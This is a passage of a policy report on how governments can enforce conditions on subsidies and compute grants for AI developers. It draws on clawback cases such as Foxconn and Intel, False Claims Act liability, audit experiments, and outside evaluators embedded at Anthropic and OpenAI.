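Wisconsin signed a much larger contract with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in 2017. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits if Foxconn invested $10 billion and created 13,000 jobs. Foxconn would receive the credits only after hiring and investing, so the state didn't need a clawback to protect its money. When hiring fell short, the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the agency in charge, refused to pay, according to PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn?*.

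In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn agreed a new contract worth up to $80 million in tax breaks. FOX6's *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million* reports that Foxconn had to employ 1,454 people and invest $676 million. The maximum credit per promised job fell from about $219,000 to $55,000.

Under the smaller targets, Foxconn needed at least 481 eligible jobs for 2020. It had 579, and WEDC awarded it $28.8 million. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had qualified for $62.9 million in total, with 1,242 jobs and almost $717 million invested. WEDC (2025) then raised the maximum to $96 million in return for a further $569 million investment and 1,374 more jobs.

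Because the state paid afterwards, missing evidence also counted against Foxconn, which had to prove that its wages were eligible. Under a clawback, the burden of proof would have been on the state. Foxconn had to hire an accounting firm to check its figures. The firm couldn't verify how many hours some employees had worked outside Wisconsin, so WEDC excluded all the wages of 69 people, including $4.4 million for work inside the state. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022), a review by the state auditor, found that WEDC had followed the law and the contract.

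WisPolitics' *Gov. Evers announces renegotiated Foxconn contract to save taxpayers $2.77 billion*, a press release from the governor, says that local incentives and road building, on top of the tax credits, had brought the original package to more than $4 billion. The governor also spoke of protecting hundreds of millions of dollars that the state and local communities had already invested in infrastructure. Compute is more like the roads than the tax credits, because a state can't take it back once it has been used. A state that wants the protection Wisconsin had from being able to refuse tax credits would have to make the developer pay for the compute first and refund it as the developer meets each condition. A large developer could do that easily, while a start-up would probably need a loan.

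### The CHIPS Act and Intel's shares

Commerce also pays most CHIPS grants after the company reaches a milestone. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in direct funding. Excluding Intel, which got unusual terms, the share paid out was only about 22 per cent. GAO found that companies had completed 24 milestones, and that every one with a contractual due date was completed on time. No unfinished milestone was due yet, so there is little evidence of how firmly Commerce would act against a late company.

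Commerce has been willing to move clawback dates. One company renegotiated the schedule for two projects, including their clawback dates, and now expects to finish both projects two years later than planned. The company told auditors it wanted to add a third project that could start production sooner. The trade may have been sensible, but it also shows that a company can remove the threat of a clawback by renegotiating before the deadline.

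Intel gave the US government shares in exchange for dropping many of the conditions on its award. The Commerce Department had awarded Intel $7.865 billion for six projects and had paid about $2.2 billion by August 2025. The government then agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion early, along with $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a separate programme to supply chips for defence. In return, it got the right to 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company.

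Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 27 August, lists what the government gave up: the remaining construction and production milestones, its share of the projects' cash flow, and the workforce rules that went beyond the law. Commerce treated the projects as complete because Intel had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, whether or not it had finished the factories. According to the notice, Commerce may still reclaim some or all of the awards if Intel breaks the remaining rules, such as those on expanding in certain foreign countries or spending the money on dividends. Some press coverage, including Notebookcheck's, reported more broadly that officials would remove the clawback terms on money already paid.

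The stake rose in value from $8.9 billion at the time of the deal to about $44.6 billion in July 2026. But Commerce no longer requires Intel to report on the original milestones, so it has a weaker contractual claim to the factories it set out to fund. A state that accepted shares in place of a promise to publish a model could likewise profit even if the model were never published.

| Case | Support offered | Paid before the dispute or change | What the government recovered or kept |
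|---|---|---|---|
| GM | $60.3 million | $60.3 million | $28 million in agreed repayment, plus $12 million for the community |
| Foxconn | $2.85 billion in state credits | None | All the credits, then a new offer of $80 million |
| Natcast | $7.4 billion | Part of the award | The unpaid part and most of the rest, but not $64.1 million |
| Intel | $7.865 billion | About $2.2 billion | No repayment; shares in return for faster payment and fewer conditions |

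### Whether clawback clauses change what companies do

The best statistical evidence comes from tax credits for hiring. In a 2017 study, David Neumark and Diego Grijalva compared official employment data across American states over time and found that hiring credits did more for job growth when the state could recapture them from companies that missed their targets. JLARC's *Findings of peer-reviewed research*, a table by the Virginia legislature's research staff, adds that credits may have increased hiring more than employment, because some companies hired and fired more people.

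This is encouraging for clawbacks, but states that write recapture clauses may design or manage their programmes better in other ways. The study measured jobs, which the state can count from payroll records, unlike forbidden uses of a model.

One study in the same table matched companies subsidised by a Kansas programme with similar unsubsidised ones and found no effect on employment. In a survey, only about 20 per cent of companies said they would have hired fewer people without the subsidy. The other companies, much like a well-resourced developer, lose very little if the state takes the subsidy back.

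States also don't always use the clauses they have. Good Jobs First's *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a survey more than a decade old, found that 10 per cent of major state programmes didn't require companies to report results. Even states with adequate monitoring often failed to act decisively against companies that broke the terms.

### What a minority stake lets a state do

American officials are now asking for shares in many more companies. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give seven companies a total of $874 million for research on chips and other computing hardware. The largest sums would go to GlobalFoundries ($300 million) and the memory company Kepler ($245 million). The department would take a "minority, non-controlling" stake in each company, and it said the purpose was a better return for taxpayers. The awards were not yet final,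 so the department could still negotiate stronger rights.

Ordinary minority shares are a poor way to enforce a condition. Other shareholders can outvote the state, as they could outvote India in Sarvam. The American government has no board seat at Intel and must generally vote as the board recommends. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August lists exceptions, including votes on actions that would violate the share agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The government can vote freely in those cases, but it has less than a tenth of the votes. It also can't threaten a quick sale, because it had to keep the shares for a year and afterwards can sell them only through offerings to a broad group of investors.

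The Intel deal also contains a much stronger deterrent. The government holds a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million newly issued shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. At the July 2026 share price of $102.99, the government would then pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $24.8 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear most of that $20 billion difference, so they have a strong reason to keep that stake at 51 per cent or more until the warrant expires in 2030.

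The warrant works well because its trigger is easy to observe and the loss grows with the company's value. A compute contract could use the same design for a promise not to sell the weights or move the company abroad. The developer would not need cash to pay, but courts might still apply the penalty rule.

The Intel deal also includes something close to the deposits of shares that Williamson's theory suggests. About 159 million of the shares are in escrow, held by a third party until the government makes its Secure Enclave payments. If some payments never happen, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the corresponding shares for nothing and the other half are cancelled. At $25 a share, the government would gain about $2.0 billion by paying nothing and only $0.8 billion by paying in full. It does better by paying only if the share price is above $40. Below that, it has a financial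 reason to find fault with Intel, which is the kind of temptation Williamson warned about.

A "golden share" gives the state a veto over particular decisions, however few shares it owns. The American government got one in US Steel in return for approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel, and can use it to block plant closures. A state could ask an AI developer for a veto over moving its headquarters, selling the company or transferring its model weights. But a veto applies only to decisions the company takes openly, so it may not stop a developer from ignoring its promises in day-to-day work.

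Owning shares in a developer could also make a state reluctant to punish it. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that OpenAI has suggested giving the American government 5 per cent of the company. The talks were at an early stage in July 2026, and the plan might need approval from Congress. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion.

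A fine would cost the government little as a shareholder. If OpenAI paid a $1.67 billion fine, the government's shares would lose roughly $84 million in value, far less than the government collected. But if the government made OpenAI withdraw an important model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper and collect nothing. A state that holds shares therefore has more reason to hesitate over a ban or a suspension than over a fine. It could reduce this conflict of interest by putting the shares in an independent fund and leaving enforcement to an agency that isn't responsible for the fund's returns.

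## Court records: liability for false certifications of compliance

A clawback normally recovers no more than the state gave, but American law lets the federal government recover three times its loss from anyone who lied to get public money or property. A developer that falsely certifies that it has met the conditions of a compute grant could therefore face a fraud claim as well as a contract dispute.

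The relevant law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish dishonest army suppliers. Settlements and judgments under it came to a record of more than $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion. The government has not collected all of this money, as the total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

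No court appears to have applied the Act to a compute grant. The most similar cases involve universities and contractors that allegedly gave the government false research data or false statements about cybersecurity.

### What the government has to prove

Liability first requires a claim, which the U.S. Code (2020) defines as a request for money or property, under a contract or otherwise. The request can go to a contractor instead of an official if the government supplies part of the money or property and the recipient will use it to advance a government programme. A developer that applies for compute to a private company running a government supercomputer could therefore be making a claim.

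The claim, or a statement supporting it, must also be false. A developer that turned inspectors away and then certified that it had admitted them has made an express false statement. Omissions can make a claim false too. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a health care company had billed public insurance programmes for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The law professor Ronald Mann explains in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that the Supreme Court treated such a bill as a possible half-truth. A developer might make the same kind of implied false claim by describing its progress in a request for more GPU-hours without disclosing that it had skipped the required safety tests.

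The developer is liable only if it knew that the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk. The government doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to defraud it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies that reported their higher retail prices as "usual and customary" although they offered many customers discounts. The lower courts had ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and held that the test is what the pharmacies themselves believed when they submitted the claims. An AI company therefore couldn't escape liability with a clever reading of "open weights" if internal messages showed that its executives had never believed that reading.

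Finally, the false statement must be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court made this a demanding test in *Escobar*. Suppose a contract requires American-made staplers and the supplier uses foreign ones. The government might have the right to withhold payment, but if it would pay anyway, the lie is probably not material. By contrast, the Court thought a requirement that guns shoot could be material even if the contract didn't make it a condition of payment.

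Mann expected the health care company to win when the case returned to the appeals court, because Massachusetts had investigated the company and imposed only a small fine. But the appeals court let the suit continue later that year, so the materiality test can be met. A secret sale of model weights abroad would probably be material if the government had granted the compute for national security reasons, but a progress report that was two weeks late probably wouldn't be.

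### What a false certification costs

Someone who breaks the Act owes triple damages plus a penalty for each violation. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, which inflation adjustments have raised to roughly $14,000 to $28,000. The total is large for a hospital that sends thousands of false bills, but a developer that made twelve false monthly requests for compute would owe at most about $336,000 in penalties, so nearly all of its liability would come from the damages.

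In the $20 million example, triple damages are $60 million, or $18 million in expectation at a p of 0.3. To deter the start-up from a breach that would gain it $40 million, p would have to rise to two-thirds. Even then, the start-up could pay the $60 million only if it still had most of its gain. The large developer would gain $500 million from a breach, so it would be $440 million ahead even if the government caught it every time.

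The court can reduce the damages to double if a defendant reports its violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully. The defendant must report before a case begins and before it knows of an investigation. In the example, a developer that reported itself would pay $40 million instead of facing a 30 per cent chance of paying $60 million. A developer that cared only about the average loss would keep quiet unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above two-thirds.

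Settlements can also fall well short of triple damages. The Georgia Institute of Technology's research corporation paid $875,000, double the $437,500 designated as restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. A settlement at double the $20 million grant would have an expected cost of $12 million at a p of 0.3.

### Whether free computing time is property

The Act doesn't define "property". This hardly matters if the state pays a cloud company for the GPU-hours, because the company bills the government for money. A developer that lied to get the hours has caused the cloud company to present a false claim, which the Act also forbids. It is unsettled whether the Act covers free time on a government-owned computer.

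A developer could argue that it received a service, and cite *Lund v. Commonwealth*, a 1977 case about a graduate student who used a university computer without permission. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's larceny law didn't cover computer time. The legislature later changed the law to include it.

The government could reply that it owns the chips, and that exclusive use of them for a fixed period resembles a lease, which is a kind of property. It could also cite *Kelly v. United States* (2020), in which the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of officials who had closed traffic lanes to punish a mayor. The Court still accepted that a scheme to take the paid labour of public employees can be a scheme to take property. *Lund* and *Kelly* were both criminal cases under other laws, so neither settles the question. The government probably has the better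 argument, since it pays for machine time as it does for labour and could have sold the hours. To avoid depending on that argument, a state could give the developer vouchers for commercial cloud computing.

### What the computing time would be worth in court

Suppose the grant is 10 million GPU-hours with a market price of $2 each. The government would claim a loss of $20 million. The developer might reply that the chips would otherwise have stood idle and that running them cost only 30 cents an hour, which would cut the loss to $3 million and the tripled damages to $9 million. A waiting list for the machine would help the government by showing that another applicant could have used the hours.

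The court would also have to decide whether to reduce damages by the value of anything the government received. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld damages of three times the full value of research grants that the battery company Lithium Power Technologies won with false statements. The grants were meant to support eligible small businesses, so the government got none of the intended benefit when the money went to an ineligible one. By the same reasoning, a developer that lied about its eligibility might owe triple the full $20 million. A developer that qualified honestly and then lied about one later condition could argue that the government still got most of what it wanted.

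These settlements show how much the amounts can differ:

| Recipient | What it allegedly misrepresented | Settlement | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University (2019) | Research data in federal grant applications and reports | $112.5 million | $33.75 million |
| Illumina (2025) | Security of gene-sequencing machines | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | Compliance with security rules in defence contracts | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
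| Pennsylvania State University (2024) | Dates by which it would fix security gaps | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | A security score for the whole campus | $875,000 | $201,250 |

All five cases settled, so no court decided whether these allegations were true. Georgia Tech's research corporation denied them.

The Duke case began after a laboratory researcher allegedly falsified data that the university then used to win and keep grants from the National Institutes of Health and the Environmental Protection Agency. The government could argue that it would not have made the grants at all, because the alleged falsehoods were in the science it was paying for.

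The universities in the cybersecurity cases had still done the research. Penn State's settlement covered 15 contracts or subcontracts, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) notes that the agreement doesn't mention restitution, and suggests the government may have struggled to prove damages because no security breach had occurred. A government whose safety inspectors lost access might similarly be unable to show that the missed inspections had cost it any money.

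The allegations against Georgia Tech sound more serious than its $875,000 payment suggests. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* alleges that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research ran no antivirus software until December 2021, and that the university reported a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that none of its contracts used. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) describes the payment as far below what people had expected.

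Larger companies have paid more, though not enough to threaten them. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the Raytheon settlement covered 29 contracts and subcontracts. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* says Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with security flaws for more than seven years. Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) adds that the company allegedly claimed, falsely, to follow cybersecurity standards. Cybersecurity settlements totalled more than $52 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was triple the previous year's amount but less than 1 per cent of the total recovered under the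 Act.

### Hiding a duty to repay

A developer may make its last request for compute years before it breaks a promise. If it then signs a false annual certificate, the certificate doesn't support a new claim, because the developer isn't asking for anything. This is a serious gap for conditions that continue after training.

A developer could be liable under a separate provision of the False Claims Act even if its original application was honest. The provision covers anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an obligation to pay money or transmit property to the government, which lawyers call a reverse false claim. The U.S. Code defines an obligation as an "established duty, whether or not fixed", and the duty can come from a contract or a grant.

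Whether a duty is established depends on how the government writes the contract. In 2016, in a case against the chemical company DuPont, a federal appeals court held that a regulatory penalty was not an obligation until the government assessed it. A developer could use that reasoning against a clause under which the ministry "may" demand repayment after an investigation. The government would have a stronger case if the contract made $20 million due automatically on the day the developer sold the weights. A developer that concealed the sale would then also be concealing a debt, and triple damages could again reach $60 million.

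A promise to give the government a copy of the final weights might also count, because it is a duty to transmit property, but a court would first have to accept that model weights are property. If the developer handed over an inferior version and kept the best one, the damages might depend on the missing model's value to the government, which could be much more than the price of the GPU-hours. A promise to publish the weights is harder to fit under this rule because the developer owes the files to the public.

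### Why insiders may raise the chance of detection

The Act lets private people bring qui tam suits, in which they sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. A whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives the government the evidence. The government then has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue the suit alone.

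The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. An engineer who exposed a false certification in the $20 million example could receive $9 million to $18 million if the government recovered the full $60 million. Few ministries could pay an inspector nearly that much, and the engineer may already know which training run produced the commercial model.

In all five cases in the table, the whistleblower had worked for the organisation. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued the university, and a former chief information officer of a Penn State laboratory sued Penn State. A former director of engineering sued Raytheon, and SecurityWeek reports that a former employee sued Illumina.

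Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in the 2025 financial year, while the government opened 401 investigations. More than $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments, about 78 per cent, came from whistleblower suits. These figures don't show what share of all fraud whistleblowers found, but the government would have had far fewer cases without them.

The effect on an AI developer depends partly on how many employees know about the breach. If ten people know and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If only two founders know, it is 19 per cent. Employees influence each other, so the true figure for ten people may be lower, and the government still has to prove the case. But a developer that sells a forbidden version of its model to thousands of customers will struggle to limit that knowledge to a few people.

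A start-up's employees have weaker reasons to sue. They get a share only of what the government collects, and the company may have nothing left after paying its other creditors. They may also own shares that the case would make worthless. These cases can take years. The Georgia Tech whistleblowers sued in July 2022 and the case settled in September 2025. In that time, an AI developer could have released several new models.

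### Writing a certification that can be false

If a developer intends to publish its weights when it promises to, but changes its mind a year later, it has breached the contract without making a false claim, because its original statement was true. To prove a false claim, the government would have to show that the developer never meant to publish, which usually takes internal documents or a witness.

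Penn State's case suggests that a statement about the future can create liability. The university had told the Defense Department which security controls it lacked, but it allegedly misrepresented when it would put them in place and didn't follow its own plans. A compute contract could require dated plans for testing and release, with a new signed statement each time the developer asks for more GPU-hours. A developer that had abandoned its plans would then have to disclose that or sign a false statement.

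Vague conditions make certifications almost useless. After *SuperValu*, an unclear term doesn't excuse a developer that knew its statement was false. But if the contract requires "responsible development", managers can sincerely believe almost any practice qualifies. The certification should state facts that somebody can check:

| Condition | Certification that is hard to prove false | Certification that could be proved false |
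|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | "We support open AI." | "The files we published on 1 March are the final weights from this training run." |
| Allow inspection | "We cooperate with inspectors." | "We have refused no request for an inspection since 1 January." |
| Limit transfers | "We protect our model." | "Nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights, except the companies listed here." |
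| Stay in the country | "We remain committed to this country." | "Everyone who can approve a new release works at the address below." |

The statement should also identify the exact model and computers it covers, so that a developer can't report on an environment that doesn't exist, as Georgia Tech allegedly did. The government then needs evidence that the statement is false, which might come from an insider or the computing centre's workload logs.

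The person who signs should have to check each fact with the engineers responsible for it. An executive who avoids asking may already be liable for deliberate ignorance, but a required procedure makes that ignorance easier to prove. Weak oversight can also cost the organisation money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia reports in *Georgia Tech and Georgia Tech Research Corporation to Pay $90,000* that the two institutions paid that amount in a separate case over allegations that they had not supervised staff well enough to detect false claims to the National Science Foundation.

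A short list of conditions that the government would enforce is probably more useful than making developers certify everything. Under *Escobar*, calling every rule essential wouldn't make every rule material. American contractors and grantees already face several new certifications, including on civil rights and foreign ownership, according to the law firm Dorsey's *False Claims Act Settlements Set New Record*. An honest developer may worry about a whistleblower suit over a minor mistake and decide not to apply.

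### When the government knows, or wants the case to end

The government can weaken its own case by continuing to pay after it discovers a breach. JD Supra's *FCA Deeper Dive* summarises the materiality factors from *Escobar*. If the government pays a claim in full although it knows that the recipient violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. If it consistently refuses to pay over the same violation, and the defendant knows this, the requirement was probably material.

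An agency that learns of a false certification should withhold the remaining GPU-hours, or at least record why it is releasing them and what the developer must correct. This may be hard for officials who want the project to succeed. But if they let one favoured company ignore a condition, other companies can cite that decision when the government tries to enforce the same condition against them.

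The government can also end a whistleblower's case. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit about clinical trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine (Willett, 2026). The government had declined to take over the case but later stepped in to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be expensive to litigate. Judges defer heavily to such requests. A government could probably use similar arguments to protect an AI company that it considered important to national policy.

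### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

Defendants have argued for years that private whistleblowers can't exercise the government's power to enforce the law. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted one version of this argument and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and related companies of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The judge ruled that Zafirov was acting as an officer of the United States, and that the Constitution requires the president or another authorised official to appoint such officers.

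On 1 September 2026 an appeals court reversed that decision. Judge Branch (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that a whistleblower has no continuing government position, since the role lasts for one case, carries no regular pay and can't pass to a replacement. The court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge: that whistleblower suits take executive power away from the president, and that they leave the president too little control over how the law is enforced.

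The dispute could still reach the Supreme Court. At least three justices have expressed concern about whether these suits are constitutional, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reported in September that challenges were also pending in two other appeals courts. If whistleblower suits became unlawful, the Attorney General could still sue under the Act, and insiders could still send the government tips. But insiders would lose the reward the Act now gives them, so p would probably fall.

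### Europe and Britain

Neither the EU nor Britain has a general law that combines triple damages with rewards for whistleblowers who sue. The closest EU equivalent is probably the 2017 directive on fraud against the Union's financial interests, which requires member states to treat such fraud as a crime. It covers false statements used to obtain "funds or assets" from the EU budget, and the use of those funds or assets for the wrong purpose. The rule on wrongful use could be valuable for compute, because it may apply even if the developer's application was honest. But it is uncertain whether GPU-hours count as assets, just as it is uncertain whether they count as property in America.

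EU bodies can also exclude dishonest recipients from funding and fine them up to 10 per cent of the value of the contract or grant. For a grant worth $20 million, the fine would be at most $2 million, compared with $60 million in America.

In Britain, the nearest equivalent is the Fraud Act 2006, which makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false statement in order to gain money or other property. The Act's separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly covers only services that are meant to be paid for, so it seems a poor fit for free compute. Since September 2025, large organisations can also face an unlimited fine if an employee commits fraud for their benefit and they had no reasonable procedures to prevent it. That rule would cover a well-resourced developer, but most start-ups would be too small. Prosecutors have to prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than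 in an American civil case. An engineer who reports the fraud has no right to a share of the fine.

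## Field experiments and practice: audits and inspections

A developer faces no penalty for a false certificate if nobody discovers it, and a state can't count on an employee to report it every time. An audit right lets the state check for itself. Public grants have included audit clauses for decades, though officials wrote them mostly to find out how recipients had spent money.

### What ordinary audit clauses allow

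According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the standard rules for federal grants give officials the right to see any records "pertinent to the Federal award", visit the premises and interview staff. This right belongs to the agency that made the grant, the inspectors general (the government's internal watchdogs), the head of GAO, and anyone they authorise. The rules don't list what officials may copy, but they allow access for audits and "any other official use". Agencies can also apply these rules to companies.

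A recipient must keep its records for three years after its final financial report, or longer if an audit or lawsuit is under way, and the right of access lasts as long as it keeps them. A developer that files its last report in March 2027 could therefore delete its training records in March 2030, unless the agency has told it in writing to keep them. That period is too short for checking a promise that runs until 2032. The rules work better for revenue conditions, because if the award requires reports on income earned after the project ends, the recipient must keep those records for three years after the financial year in which it earned the income.

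The European Commission's (2026) standard agreement for EU research grants is more demanding. Auditors may ask for any information they need to verify compliance, including complete accounts and individual salary statements, and may bring an outside firm onto the premises. The company can object to that firm on grounds of commercial confidentiality or conflict of interest, and it has 30 days to comment on the draft report. The EU's anti-fraud office, public prosecutor and Court of Auditors can also investigate. Each grant sets its own deadline for starting an audit, so a compute grant based on this agreement could set a late one. Serious, repeated breaches in one grant can also cost the company money in its other EU grants.

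None of this clearly gives anyone the right to test a model. Suppose a developer has promised that its model will refuse to help with cyberattacks. Its accounts and files show what it spent on safety testing and what its own testers found, but to check the promise, an inspector has to put thousands of questions to the model, sometimes with the product's filters switched off. That takes specialist staff, computing time, and either the weights or a connection to a machine that holds them.

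An American agency could argue that the weights are a record pertinent to the award, but the argument is much weaker for a new version the developer trained two years later in its own data centre. The rules also forbid agencies from adding their own access requirements. An agency that wants to test the model would probably have to make testing part of the funded project or rely on a statute. The European wording is broader, since "any information" might include a model's answers, but a well-advised company would dispute that reading.

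### How much audits change behaviour

The best evidence on audits comes from public spending and pollution. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. In a randomly chosen group, officials announced before construction that government auditors would certainly check the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the spending each village had reported.

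Telling villages that they would certainly be audited cut the missing share of spending from about 28 per cent to 19 per cent. That is a large effect, but more than two-thirds of the loss remained. An audit rate of 100 per cent therefore still leaves p far below 1. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives. A developer might similarly move a breach to a subsidiary or a model version that the contract doesn't let inspectors see.

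Brazil has audited municipalities chosen by public lottery since 2003. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to compare municipalities that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. They estimate that the reduction came mostly from officials' fear of legal and other consequences, and less from fear of losing an election.

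The Brazilian effect of 8 per cent is smaller than the Indonesian one, a fall of about 30 per cent in missing spending, but it excludes whatever the lottery itself had deterred, because all the municipalities in the comparison already knew they might be picked. For a compute grant, the legal action matters more than the exact percentage. A ministry that audits developers but never sanctions one should probably expect a smaller effect than Brazil's.

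Brazil could also draw lots among thousands of municipalities, while a compute programme may have five large recipients. A lottery among five saves little money and leaves most of the public's compute unchecked. It makes more sense to audit all five and draw lots for the visit date, the model version to test and the employees to interview.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team remeasured a sample of the same chimneys and pipes, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

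Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and in response the plants reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the reform introduced its main changes together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the central payment and the repeat measurements.

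Random visits can also miss the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment, which ran in Gujarat at the same time and included many of the same plants. It doubled the rate of inspections and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own staff, who could pick their targets, found more of the extreme polluters. A compute programme should probably combine random checks with a budget for following up tips and suspicious records.

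Paying auditors centrally should work for AI models much as it did for factories, because in both cases an auditor who wants to be hired again will avoid upsetting the client. A second team can also repeat the test if the developer has kept the exact version that the first team examined.

Standards may transfer less well. A smoke reading is either above or below the limit, but AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly verify (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An auditor asked whether a model is "safe" would have to rely heavily on judgment, and a developer could always find an expert who disagreed. Auditors can much more easily verify a factual condition, such as a promise that the published files are the final weights.

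Gujarat also had many auditors to assign. Very few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and the same ones work for competing companies, so random assignment may mean choosing between three or four teams.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices in 2026. Both could afford their own compute, so these arrangements give some idea of what a well-resourced developer accepts voluntarily.

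In October, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Syzov (Сизов, 2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it considers the redactions justified.

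METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on one assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

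METR's evaluators disagreed in part with their host, Anthropic. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

But readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this made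 METR's work hard for others to verify.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The objection about authority is the most serious for enforcement. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could do little except complain publicly.

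On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

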